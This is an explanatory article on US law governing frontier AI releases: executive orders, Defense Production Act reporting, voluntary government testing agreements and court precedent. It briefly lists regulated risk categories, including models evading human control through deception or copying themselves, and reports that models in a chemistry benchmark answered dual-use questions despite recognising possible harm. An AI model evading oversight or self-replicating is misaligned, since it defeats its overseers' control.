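# Does US Law Require Permission to Release a Frontier AI Model? Voluntary Testing, Government Orders and Licensing Compared

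## What counts as permission, and who could require it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude. No general US federal statute requires developers to get the government's consent before releasing such a model. Public authorities can still restrict a release under other powers, and developers have delayed or narrowed launches at officials' request.

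Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* (2026), which circulated in late November, noted that several bipartisan bills would require evaluation before deployment but that none had become law. On 3 December, the White House met six companies that had signed a voluntary AI accord. The milestones listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) concern auditors, board committees and internal controls, and do not include approval of releases.

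Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, invites developers to give the government early access to some models. Under one clause, this scheme cannot be read as authorizing a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, also treats the order as stopping short of licensing, and leaves it to Congress to consider whether to require testing. But the clause does not remove powers that agencies already hold under other laws. In 2026 the administration used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

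Requests are harder to classify. Semafor reported in June 2026 that the White House had asked OpenAI to limit its next model to users the government approved. A White House official later said that the White House does not provide approvals for private companies' AI releases, according to CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Both reports can be true, because a request to hold back a product is not a legal refusal, and a company that agrees to it has not obtained a permit. The company still may not have felt free to decline. Ramkumar's Wall Street Journal report, *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (2026), cited industry executives who thought it risky to bypass the voluntary review, particularly if safety concerns came up afterwards.

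### Forms of control

Governments have several ways to involve themselves in the launch of a product, and most of them do not amount to permission.

| Form | What it means | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | A person or firm may not carry on an activity until a public authority consents | A driving licence |
| Preclearance | A firm must obtain consent for one particular product or release before it goes out | A building permit for one extension to a house |
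| Notification duty | A person must tell the government something, but need not wait for consent unless the law adds a waiting period | A traveller entering the US with more than $10,000 in cash must report it, and may then bring it in |
| Disclosure duty | A firm must give information to the public or to its customers | The ingredients list on packaged food |
| Audit duty | A firm must let an independent examiner check its records or conduct | An outside accountant's audit of a listed company's accounts |
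| Self-certification | The maker declares that its product meets the legal standard and sells it without prior approval | An adult's bicycle helmet |
| Voluntary test | The owner invites an outsider to examine something, with no legal duty to do so | A household that asks the fire department to check its smoke alarms |

Only a licence or preclearance requirement makes it unlawful to launch a model without government consent. Lawyers call a system with either requirement a licensing regime. The other forms can take a great deal of a company's time and money, and a company that ignores a legal duty may face penalties, but the company still decides whether to launch.

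The line between these categories is not always clear. A notification duty is close to preclearance if it comes with a waiting period during which an agency can object. A voluntary test can also become a requirement over time. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that EO 14409 does not specify what happens to a developer that stays out. The firm expected that agencies might tie incentives to the scheme, and that standards from a voluntary process might later become requirements in regulation or government purchasing.

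### What "frontier" and "release" cover

Legal rules define frontier models differently, so a model can be covered by one rule and not another. Many use training compute, the amount of calculation that went into making the model, which a developer can estimate before launch. EO 14409 instead uses the model's cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides whether they pass a threshold set through a classified process.

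"Release" is an even looser term. Before any launch, a company's staff and software can use a model internally, and it may already be writing the company's code. The developer may then open it to chosen partners. CNBC reported that Anthropic gave its Mythos model to a handful of organisations under a programme called Project Glasswing, and that OpenAI has a similar consortium called Daybreak.

When a developer offers a model to the public over the internet, anyone who meets the developer's terms can send it requests. The weights, the trained parameters that make the model work, stay on servers the developer controls, so the company can cut off a user or withdraw the model altogether. In an open-weight release, anyone can download the weights and run the model on their own machines, and the developer cannot recall the copies. A regulator who wants to stop an open-weight model therefore has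 to act before release, while a model on the developer's servers can still be taken offline afterwards.

The meaning of "release" also affects timing. Under the Federal Register text, the government can get up to 30 days with a model before its developer releases it to "other trusted partners", which may happen well before the public launch. Export law defines the word differently. A company "releases" controlled technology when it lets a foreign national see it, even inside the United States, so a restriction can apply to a company's own employees before any customer has used the model.

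### Who can make a binding rule

Congress has the clearest power to require permission. Within constitutional limits such as the First Amendment's protection of speech, it can pass a statute that forbids release without consent and names the agency that decides. Federal agencies can also make binding rules, but only under powers Congress has given them. The Commerce Department can require a licence for certain exports because a statute authorizes it to, but it has no comparable general statute for releasing an AI model within the United States.

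The President can issue executive orders, which are written directives mostly addressed to officials. According to *Executive Orders*, a Congressional Research Service guide (Richards 2021), an order has legal effect only if it rests on the President's own powers under Article II of the Constitution or on a power that Congress has delegated. An order backed by a statute can bind private firms. For example, President George H. W. Bush banned financial transactions with Iraq by executive order after it invaded Kuwait in 1990, and The Conference Board's *Types of Presidential Actions* traces his authority to a 1977 emergency powers statute. Orders are easy to undo. Donald Trump rescinded his predecessor's 2023 order on AI on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office.

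States can regulate companies that do business within their borders unless federal law displaces the state rule. In 2025 California enacted SB 53, which Ropple, in *California Enacts SB 53 Setting New Standards for Frontier AI Safety Disclosures*, called the nation's first standardised safety disclosure regime for frontier developers. The state's Attorney General can enforce it through civil penalties (Morrison Foerster, *At the Frontier*, 2025). The state laws Tam surveyed, in California, New York, Illinois and Connecticut, cover disclosure, incident reports, audits and whistleblower protection. He listed no duty to obtain consent, though a state could impose one. In November 2026 California published non-binding recommendations for safety standards, continuing oversight of developers and emergency responses, which Varona (2026), in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*,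 described as an attempt to close a federal oversight "gap".

A judge can order a company to stop, although courts do not write licensing rules. In November 2026 four advocacy groups asked the San Francisco Superior Court to bar Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI company from developing and releasing new models. They argue, according to Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech's Advanced, Unregulated, and 'Insane' AI* (2026), that the companies create a public nuisance by knowingly deploying systems that pose catastrophic risk. The complaint restrains nobody unless a judge grants the groups' request.

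Authority is spread so widely that even a list of the rules that apply would be useful to developers. On 4 November 2026, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and vice chair of the government's Super Intelligence Task Force, said the group would set out the federal laws and regulations that apply to AI labs "in the next week or two" (The Straits Times, *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*, 2026).

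### Why an executive order alone is not enough

The leading case on what a President can impose by order arose from a steel dispute during the Korean War. The steelworkers' union called a nationwide strike for 9 April 1952, and President Harry Truman believed a stoppage would endanger national defence. A few hours before the strike was due to begin, he ordered the Secretary of Commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. Truman relied on no specific statute. He reported the seizure to Congress the next morning, Congress took no action, and the companies sued.

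In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down President Truman's order seizing steel mills because neither the Constitution nor the laws authorised it. Justice Hugo Black, writing for the Court, reasoned that the President's power had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. The government did not claim that a statute authorised the seizure, and in 1947 Congress had rejected an amendment that would have allowed such seizures in emergencies. Black held that the President's command of the armed forces did not extend to taking private property to keep production going, which was "a job for the Nation's lawmakers". The President's duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed did not authorise the seizure either, because that duty presupposes a law to execute. Like a statute, Truman's order stated a policy, set rules of conduct and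 let an official add further rules.

The same reasoning would apply to an AI licence. If a President ordered companies not to release frontier models without the Commerce Department's approval, and cited no statute, that order too would make a rule for private firms and leave an official to fill in the details. A company that released a model anyway could argue in court that it had broken no law.

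Jackson's test was more flexible than Black's, and Richards reports that courts use it to decide whether a President may act. Under this test, presidential power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action. It is lowest when the action conflicts with the expressed or implied will of Congress, and Jackson put the steel seizure in this category because Congress had already provided other procedures. When Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the action falls in a "zone of twilight", where the outcome may depend more on events than on theory.

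A defender of an AI licensing order could try to place it in Justice Jackson's "zone of twilight". Congress has passed no general law on releases, and Jackson accepted that congressional inaction may sometimes "enable, if not invite" a President to act alone. But the President would still need some independent power, and Jackson was unwilling to find one in military command when it was used to control domestic industry. Truman lost the steel seizure case even though American troops were fighting in Korea. An order based on an existing statute, for example on exports or national emergencies, would be easier to defend, and the dispute would then be over what that statute authorizes.

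Courts still use the test. The National Constitution Center's *Defining the President's Constitutional Powers to Issue Executive Orders* cites *San Francisco v. Trump* (2018), which concerned an order to withhold federal funds from cities that did not share immigration information with federal authorities. The appeals court ruled against the administration because Congress had not authorised it to withhold the money for that reason.

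Jackson also distinguished a President's "paper powers" from "his real powers", writing that a President may often win as a political leader what he cannot command under the Constitution. He had party loyalty in mind, but the point also applies to a White House request to an AI company. A company that refuses and then faces an unlawful order can rely on *Youngstown*, but the case does little for a company that agrees, since there may be no order for a court to strike down.

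### Six questions to ask of any regime

Words like "voluntary" and "approval" do not show how much control a government has over a launch. The answers to six questions do.

1. Who must submit? A rule may cover every developer, only those above a compute threshold, or only those that an official designates. If the threshold is secret, a developer may have to ask the government whether the rule applies.
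2. Is release lawful without consent? If it is, the regime is not a licensing regime, however burdensome it may be.
3. What standard applies, and who must prove it? Test results on a new model are often inconclusive. If the developer must prove safety, doubt holds up the launch. If the government must prove danger, the launch goes ahead.
4. How long does it take? A company can plan around a fixed deadline, while a review with no end date can have the same effect as a refusal. Arnold & Porter noted that an earlier draft of EO 14409 reportedly asked for access up to 90 days before release, against 30 in the signed version.
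5. What follows a refusal or a breach? A statute can provide for fines, court orders or criminal penalties. A purely voluntary scheme has none, though a company may still worry about government contracts or about blame if something goes wrong.
6. Is the decision public, and can anyone challenge it in court? The White House finished its voluntary testing framework in August 2026 and had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). As for the courts, Richards explains that the Administrative Procedure Act, the main statute on how agencies must act, does not allow direct review of the President's own actions. Challengers can instead sue over what an agency does to carry out an order. An informal phone call may leave them nothing to sue over.

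## The 2023 executive order: a duty to report, revoked in 2025

From October 2023 to January 2025, the federal government had a policy of requiring the largest AI developers to report on what they were building. President Joe Biden set the policy on 30 October 2023 in *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which fills 36 pages of the Federal Register and covers workers, privacy and civil rights as well as security. Section 4.2 mattered most to frontier developers.

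Section 4.2 instructed the Secretary of Commerce rather than companies. It gave the Secretary 90 days to start requiring reports from companies under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute.

### Who had to report

The duty applied to companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a model trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that is useful in many contexts and performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. A model met this definition even if its developer had added safeguards to stop users from using these abilities.

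Nobody can apply a definition like that with confidence before a model exists, so the order set a numerical test for Commerce to use until it wrote its own. Developers had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23.

Owners of very large computing clusters, those with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second, also had to report, whether or not they trained models themselves. At that speed, a cluster would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10^26 operations. Real training runs take longer because they use only part of the theoretical maximum.

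In September 2024 Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, and wrote that the minimum threshold was above "all or virtually all models in use". The drafters intended the thresholds for the next generation of models. State legislators later used compute thresholds too.

### What they had to disclose

Developers owed the government information on three subjects, and they owed it "on an ongoing basis":

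- **Training.** They had to describe current and planned training, including the physical and cyber protections around it.
- **Model weights.** They had to report who owned and held the weights, and how they guarded them against theft.
- **Safety tests.** They had to hand over the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, and describe what they had done in response.

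The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency, was to write guidance on red-teaming. Until it did, developers had to report the results of any tests they had run on four risks: whether the model could make biological weapons easier to obtain, find and exploit software vulnerabilities, be used to influence real or virtual events, or copy or spread itself.

The interim wording covered "any red-team testing that the company has conducted". It set no minimum number of tests and no passing score, so a company that tested less for biological risks had less to report about them. Section 4.2 set no waiting period before release and gave no official the authority to approve or block a release, although the order's opening principles called for ways to reduce risks before AI systems go into use.

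### The power behind the order

The Defense Production Act became law in September 1950, early in the Korean War. It is meant to ensure that American industry can supply what the country needs for its defence. Biden was in a stronger legal position than Truman had been when he seized the steel mills later in that war, because Biden could cite a statute. The question was how much the Act allowed.

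Section 4555 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, lets the President require reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony when necessary or appropriate to administer or enforce the Act. In 2003 Congress added that this power includes gathering information for studies of whether the country's industrial base can support the national defence. Earlier presidents had delegated such work to the Commerce Department, whose Bureau of Industry and Security regularly surveys sectors that matter to the military.

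A company that wilfully fails to provide required information commits a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The same penalties apply to anyone who wilfully discloses information that a company supplied in confidence, unless the President has determined that withholding it would harm the national defence. The public would therefore not normally have seen the reports.

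None of this gave the government power to stop a release. Section 4555 lets the government obtain information, and a company violates it by withholding that information. The next section of the U.S. Code allows a court to issue an injunction against a breach of the Act, so a judge could have ordered a developer to answer Commerce's questions. But a developer that had answered them did not breach the Act by releasing its model, so a court could not have used that section to block the release.

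The Act contains stronger powers than this one. The table of contents in the U.S. Code (2023) lists loans to private businesses, the expansion of productive capacity and help for small suppliers to modernise. Other provisions let the government give defence orders priority and allocate scarce materials. These powers are mostly for increasing production or directing goods to where they are needed. A government lawyer might try to stretch the power to allocate into a ban on releases, but section 4.2 did not use it that way.

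### A developer whose model fails its tests

Suppose that in January 2024 a developer has just finished a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, twice the threshold. Its red team finds that the model can guide someone with no scientific training through several steps towards making a dangerous pathogen, and that users can easily bypass the safeguards. The Commerce Department then sends the developer a mandatory survey.

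The developer has to describe the training run and its security, and say who holds the weights and how securely. It also has to report the red team's findings on biological weapons, even though they are bad, and explain what it has done about them. If it wilfully leaves those findings out, it commits an offence.

Once the developer has submitted all this, it has met the requirements of section 4.2 and can release the model the same week, because the order gives Commerce no power to refuse. Officials alarmed by the report can ask the company to wait. They can also warn other agencies or look for a different law that gives them power over the model, such as export controls. The company could still face lawsuits if someone used the model to cause harm.

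A second developer trains a model of the same size, finds no dangerous abilities in it and doesn't answer the survey. The second developer has broken the law, even though its model is much safer than the first developer's.

### The dispute over the Act

Critics argued that Biden had stretched a law about defence production to regulate AI in general. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, said worries about broad "societal harms", including algorithmic discrimination and job losses, drove the order. It contrasted these worries with the purpose of the Cold War law that gave the President his authority in section 4.2, which was to ensure the nation's defence.

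The wording of the Act gives the objection some force. Congress allowed the President to gather information to run the Act's own programmes and to study what industry can supply. Whether a chatbot can copy itself onto another computer has little bearing on the country's capacity to produce anything. The Bureau of Industry and Security strengthened the objection when it announced a rule to make the reports regular. It called the information vital for ensuring that AI technologies "meet stringent standards for safety and reliability", which sounds like product regulation, although neither the order nor the rule set any such standard.

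Commerce justified the reporting duty in its proposed rule, published in the Federal Register (2024). It said that makers of aircraft, tanks, missile launchers, satellites and radar, as well as developers of cybersecurity software, already used AI models to improve their products. It argued that the government needed to know how many American companies could build the most advanced models so that it could decide whether to stimulate their development. The government also needed safety results, because an unreliable model in a military system could injure or kill people, and security information, because hostile actors might disable or manipulate a model the armed forces relied on. Commerce added that the defence industry had to prepare for the possibility that foreign adversaries or terrorists might use the models to develop weapons.

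The argument is persuasive on the security of model weights and the number of developers, which are ordinary subjects for a study of a defence industry. It is also reasonable on biological weapons, since the Act's definition of national defence includes homeland security. It is weaker on the catch-all at the end of the proposed rule, which would have let the bureau ask for "other information pertaining to the safety and reliability" of a model. Commerce attributed this item to section 4.2, but the order lists only training, weights and test results. No court appears to have settled the matter before the order was revoked.

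The Commerce Department justified the reports as a study of what industry could provide for the country's defence. A later government would need a quite different argument to use the same power to hold back a commercial chatbot, so the Act is of little use to anyone who wants a licensing regime.

### The rule that Commerce proposed

On 26 January 2024, two days before its first deadline, Commerce sent a single mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. On 11 September 2024 the bureau proposed a permanent system for collecting the information and gave the public a month to comment.

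Under the proposal, anyone planning a training run above 10^26 operations within the next six months would have had to notify the bureau by email. Notifications would have been due on the 15th of January, April, July and October. The bureau would then have sent detailed questions, and the developer would have had 30 days to answer, 14 days to correct an incomplete reply and seven to clarify an unclear one. A developer with nothing new to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop. The bureau estimated that the work would take 5,000 hours a year across all companies. It planned to cover biological models in a separate survey.

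The scheme was far from preclearance, because its timetable could have let a developer release a model weeks before officials read the test results. Suppose the rule had taken effect and a developer trained a model from May to late August. It would have notified the bureau in April and July, and answered the bureau's questions before it had a finished model to test. If the tests went badly in September and the developer released the model on 1 October, its next notification would have been due on 15 October, with another 30 days to answer questions. Unless officials had asked earlier, they might not have read the test results until mid-November, about six weeks after the release.

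Some commenters wanted the bureau to learn more than this. In *Request for Comment on BIS Rule*, written for the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with extreme risks from technology, Chaudhry (2024) asked for broader quarterly reports that would describe red-teaming more accurately. He also proposed a confidential channel for workers at AI companies and a registry to track large collections of chips. IAPS's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, recommended a voluntary way for individual staff and outsiders to report. Both proposals addressed an obvious weakness of the scheme, that the government would hear about a model mainly from the company that wanted to sell it.

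The rule was still a proposal in mid-November 2024, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies. By then Donald Trump had won the presidential election. Commerce appears never to have finalized the rule or formally withdrawn it.

### What the revocation ended

Trump revoked Biden's order on the day he took office. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) cancelled 78 executive actions, and the AI order was one line in the list. Its opening statement of reasons covered diversity programmes, the border and climate policy, but did not mention AI.

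Three days later, the Trump administration's *Executive Order 14179* (2025) explained the revocation, describing certain existing AI policies as barriers to American innovation. It told senior advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and told agencies to suspend, revise or rescind any actions that stood in the way of American dominance in AI. Agencies that could not do this immediately had to offer companies every exemption the law allowed in the meantime.

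The revocation removed the President's instruction to collect the reports and much of the basis for the proposed rule, which had taken its thresholds and most of its questions from the order. The government lost a regular source of information about training runs, the security of weights and the results of dangerous-capability tests. The revocation did not change developers' freedom to release their models, because section 4.2 had never restricted releases.

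The revocation left the Defense Production Act in place, because a President cannot repeal a statute. A later President could use the Act to order new reports without going to Congress, provided it was still in force. Congress made the Act temporary, but its information-gathering power lasts for two years after the rest expires.

Biden's order had also told Commerce to propose rules requiring cloud computing companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines. That part relied on a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and on a national emergency over cyberattacks declared in 2015. In March 2025 Trump notified Congress that this emergency remained in effect, so the government still had a legal basis for such rules.

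The Congressional Research Service notes that some tasks in EO 14409, issued in 2026, resemble those in Biden's order, although the newer scheme is voluntary. The AI Safety Institute, which Commerce had set up around the time of Biden's order, continued under a new name after the order was revoked and tested models by agreement with their developers.

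## Testing agreements between developers and the Commerce Department

The first testing agreements between the US government and AI developers date from 29 August 2024, while Biden's order was still in force. The US AI Safety Institute, an office within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), signed separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would get access to each company's major new models before and after release. Both sides would also research how to measure and reduce the models' risks.

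Biden's order relied on developers' reports of their own tests. Government scientists could run tests themselves under the memoranda, which no company had to sign.

### From two companies to five

The institute continued under the new president, but in June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would be renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that "censorship and regulations" had been pursued under the guise of national security, and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators.

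CAISI's tasks changed less than this language suggests. It would still make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluate AI capabilities that might threaten national security. It would also compare American systems with those of adversaries, look for backdoors in foreign models and resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad.

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with three more developers: Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that a spokesperson had confirmed the arrangements with Anthropic and OpenAI were continuing under updated memoranda.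 The day before the announcement, news reports had suggested that the administration was considering preclearance of new models.

The Commerce Department took down its announcement of the agreements within a week. *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (Rozen, 2026) reports that the old address showed an error message on 11 May and later redirected to CAISI's site. The department and the White House did not immediately respond to Rozen's questions. The public can still read a summary of the agreements in an announcement on NIST's website dated 5 May.

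### The legal basis

CAISI has no founding statute. The Commerce Department set up the original institute after Biden's 2023 order, and Lutnick changed its name and tasks by announcement. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article from the AI policy news site Transformer, reports that no law sets out the centre's responsibilities, although bills in Congress would do so. A Commerce Secretary can therefore change the centre's tasks without a vote in Congress.

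NIST itself has a basis in statute. A guide by the Future of Life Institute lists several sections of title 15 of the U.S. Code as the source of NIST's basic authority, along with powers over reference data and voluntary product standards. As an office of NIST, CAISI can work within those powers, but they are the powers of a measurement laboratory. NIST develops ways to measure things and helps industry agree on standards, but it does not license products.

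The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) noted, around the time CAISI was renamed, that Congress had given no agency broad authority to regulate AI. CAISI therefore could not easily rely on another agency for stronger powers.

The agreements themselves add little legal force. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described the original memoranda as "non-legally binding". The 2026 versions might differ, and the official announcements summarise them without reproducing the text. Still, the Commerce Department described CAISI's agreements with developers as voluntary in 2025, and NIST wrote in 2026 that the agreements would encourage "voluntary product improvements".

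### How a test works

A test starts when a developer gives CAISI access to a model, often before its public release. NIST has not said in its announcements how long the evaluators have, or whether they use the model on the company's servers or receive its weights.

Developers frequently give evaluators a version of the model with reduced or removed safeguards. If the ordinary version refuses a request for help with a chemical weapon, the evaluator learns that the safeguard worked against that wording, but not whether the model could have given useful help. The model's underlying ability matters because users often find ways around safeguards, and anyone who stole the weights could try to remove the safeguards.

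Testing the model with its safeguards off shows evaluators what it can do. They also need to test the ordinary version to find out how hard it is for a user to use those abilities. A worrying result without safeguards therefore does not settle whether the product customers will use is safe, and a developer could reasonably argue that its safeguards make the model fit to release.

The Commerce Department told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". That list is narrower than the one in Biden's order, which also covered models that influence events or copy themselves. In a cyber test, evaluators might check whether a model can find a flaw in software and write code to exploit it. In biology and chemistry, they want to know how much a model adds to what a person could already do, which specialists call "uplift".

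The chemistry benchmark DualChem illustrates what such a test involves. Scale AI, which builds AI evaluations, developed it with the centre under a research agreement announced in February 2025, and the government chose the subject. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes 600 questions on topics such as molecular design and synthesis procedures. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Most are realistic questions that either a legitimate chemist or a would-be poisoner might ask, because earlier benchmarks had focused on openly harmful requests.

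Scale ran DualChem on roughly 30 frontier models. They typically answered about 50% of the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. Their assessments of how dangerous a question was often differed from those of experts. Even when a model identified a possible harmful use for a question, it usually answered. Scale's researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

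These figures come from a company's study of many models, not from a government test of one model before its launch. A score alone cannot settle whether to release a model. A model that answers 67% of dual-use questions correctly may be a good chemistry tutor, a hazard or both, and the benchmark has no pass mark. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, said it was for the government to analyse the results and make the policy decisions.

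Fenkell also said the government needs private tests because models learn from widely distributed benchmarks, so a high score on a public test may mean only that the model was trained on the questions. Scale withheld DualChem's data for this reason, but outsiders cannot easily check a secret test.

### Other agencies and classified testing

CAISI convenes the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies. Evaluators from across the government may take part in CAISI's tests, and they regularly give feedback through the taskforce. The Commerce Department's 2025 statement named the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies as CAISI's partners.

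These agencies have knowledge that a standards laboratory lacks. The Energy Department, for example, includes the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2024) with NIST committed the two agencies to work together on AI safety before CAISI got its present tasks.

The 2026 agreements also support testing in classified environments, an expansion from the 2025 statement, which had put CAISI in charge of unclassified evaluations. Classified settings let evaluators ask about weapons without revealing what the government knows, or compare a model's answer with secret information. But a developer's engineers may lack the security clearance to see exactly what went wrong, which makes the problem harder to fix. EO 14409 has since created a separate classified process for measuring cyber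 capabilities, under other agencies.

### What happens to the results

After a test, CAISI can share its findings with the developer and other parts of the government. In 2024 the institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's 2026 announcement, the agreements aim to support information-sharing, product improvements and a clear understanding within government of what AI can do.

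After testing, the developer decides whether to retrain the model, strengthen the safeguards, delay the launch or go ahead as planned. The announcements leave unclear whether it may publish the findings or advertise that the government tested its product. Testing under these agreements has no announced standard for passing, so customers cannot infer from a CAISI test that a model passed.

Some developers describe outside tests in system cards, the technical documents they publish alongside a model. Transformer compared the cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The cards listed several vulnerabilities found by the UK AI Security Institute and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found less, or its findings may have stayed private.

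By 5 May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. NIST gave this total after mentioning pre-release tests, post-release assessments and other research, so it is unclear how many of the evaluations took place before release. The announcement omits the models' names, their scores and any changes developers made as a result. The unreleased models may have been unfinished or built for internal use, so their status does not show that they failed an evaluation.

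CAISI has been more open about Chinese models. It published evaluations of DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and May 2026. Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina, cited both in a letter to two White House officials. CAISI needed no agreement with DeepSeek, because anyone can download the models.

On 26 June, Senator Budd wrote to ask the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible", because the centre's public reports appeared to have stopped. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the Wall Street Journal had reported earlier that month, citing unnamed sources, that officials told CAISI to pause the reports while the administration put EO 14409 into effect. Budd supported a role for the National Security Agency, but argued that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek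 had helped businesses avoid unsafe products.

The centre has stopped publishing reports on how safely particular AI systems perform, which would help the public judge a release. The Associated Press reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research, but this is slightly too broad, because NIST has since listed a document from the renamed centre on how to prepare for incidents during AI training and evaluation, and Scale published DualChem.

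### Delay, veto and withdrawal

Neither the 2024 nor the 2026 announcement mentions a power to delay or veto a release. The agreements are unlikely to contain one that a court could enforce, because no statute gives CAISI regulatory authority. Transformer wrote that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to CAISI.

In 2026 the administration intervened in launches, but not through the testing agreements. The Commerce Department used export controls to restrict Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. CAISI seems to have tested the model only days before it went offline, and Transformer concluded that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the outcome. CAISI also played only a minor role when the administration delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

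A test can still affect a launch indirectly. If CAISI finds that a model is unusually good at breaking into computers, officials elsewhere in the government may learn of it and use a power that CAISI lacks. A developer that voluntarily submits a model may therefore give the government evidence for a compulsory order, which could discourage companies from taking part.

The announcements do not set out what happens if a developer withdraws. Under a non-binding memorandum, the government could not sue for access to the next model. CAISI could still test that model after launch, as any customer could, but it would lose early access and access to the version without safeguards. The developer would lose the government's feedback, including any advice based on classified information, but could still release the model unless another law prohibited it.

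### Who the testers answer to

In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributed his removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic, where Burns had worked as a researcher. The government could have addressed the reasonable concern about a director testing his former employer's models by keeping him out of those tests. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, then also became the centre's acting head, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

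By October the centre had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. The change of name gave the centre no new legal authority. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page still describes it as the industry's main point of contact for testing, now of "commercial SI systems".

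A more serious question about independence arose on 8 November. Two former officials said anonymously that the government had recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to a White House office, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Critics feared political officials might alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the President could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money.

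CAISI has never had a court's independence. It belongs to a department whose Secretary the President can fire at will, and no statute protects its director or requires its findings to be made public. An informal channel to the White House is still a significant change, because it can bypass the officials through whom scientists and political advisers would normally communicate. The evidence for this channel comes from two anonymous sources, who did not show that anyone had altered a test result. The pause in public reports makes such interference harder to rule out, since outsiders have no regular results to check.

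The centre's supporters also have a point when they say it is short of money. AP put the centre's annual allocation at $10 million, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. Transformer put its 2026 funding at about $15 million, because it counted half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund, and estimated that the British institute had almost six times as much. Both comparisons imply a British budget of about $80 million to $90 million. A small team with a few strong experts can run good tests, but it will struggle to examine every major model from five developers in the weeks before launch.

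### The dispute over British testing

The UK institute was testing American models before its US counterpart signed its first agreements with developers. In June 2024 Anthropic gave it Claude 3.5 Sonnet to evaluate before release. MeriTalk reported that the institute finished its tests and shared the results. The two governments had agreed that April to work together on testing.

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from the UK institute until US authorities had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to a Politico report described in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose account appears in Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

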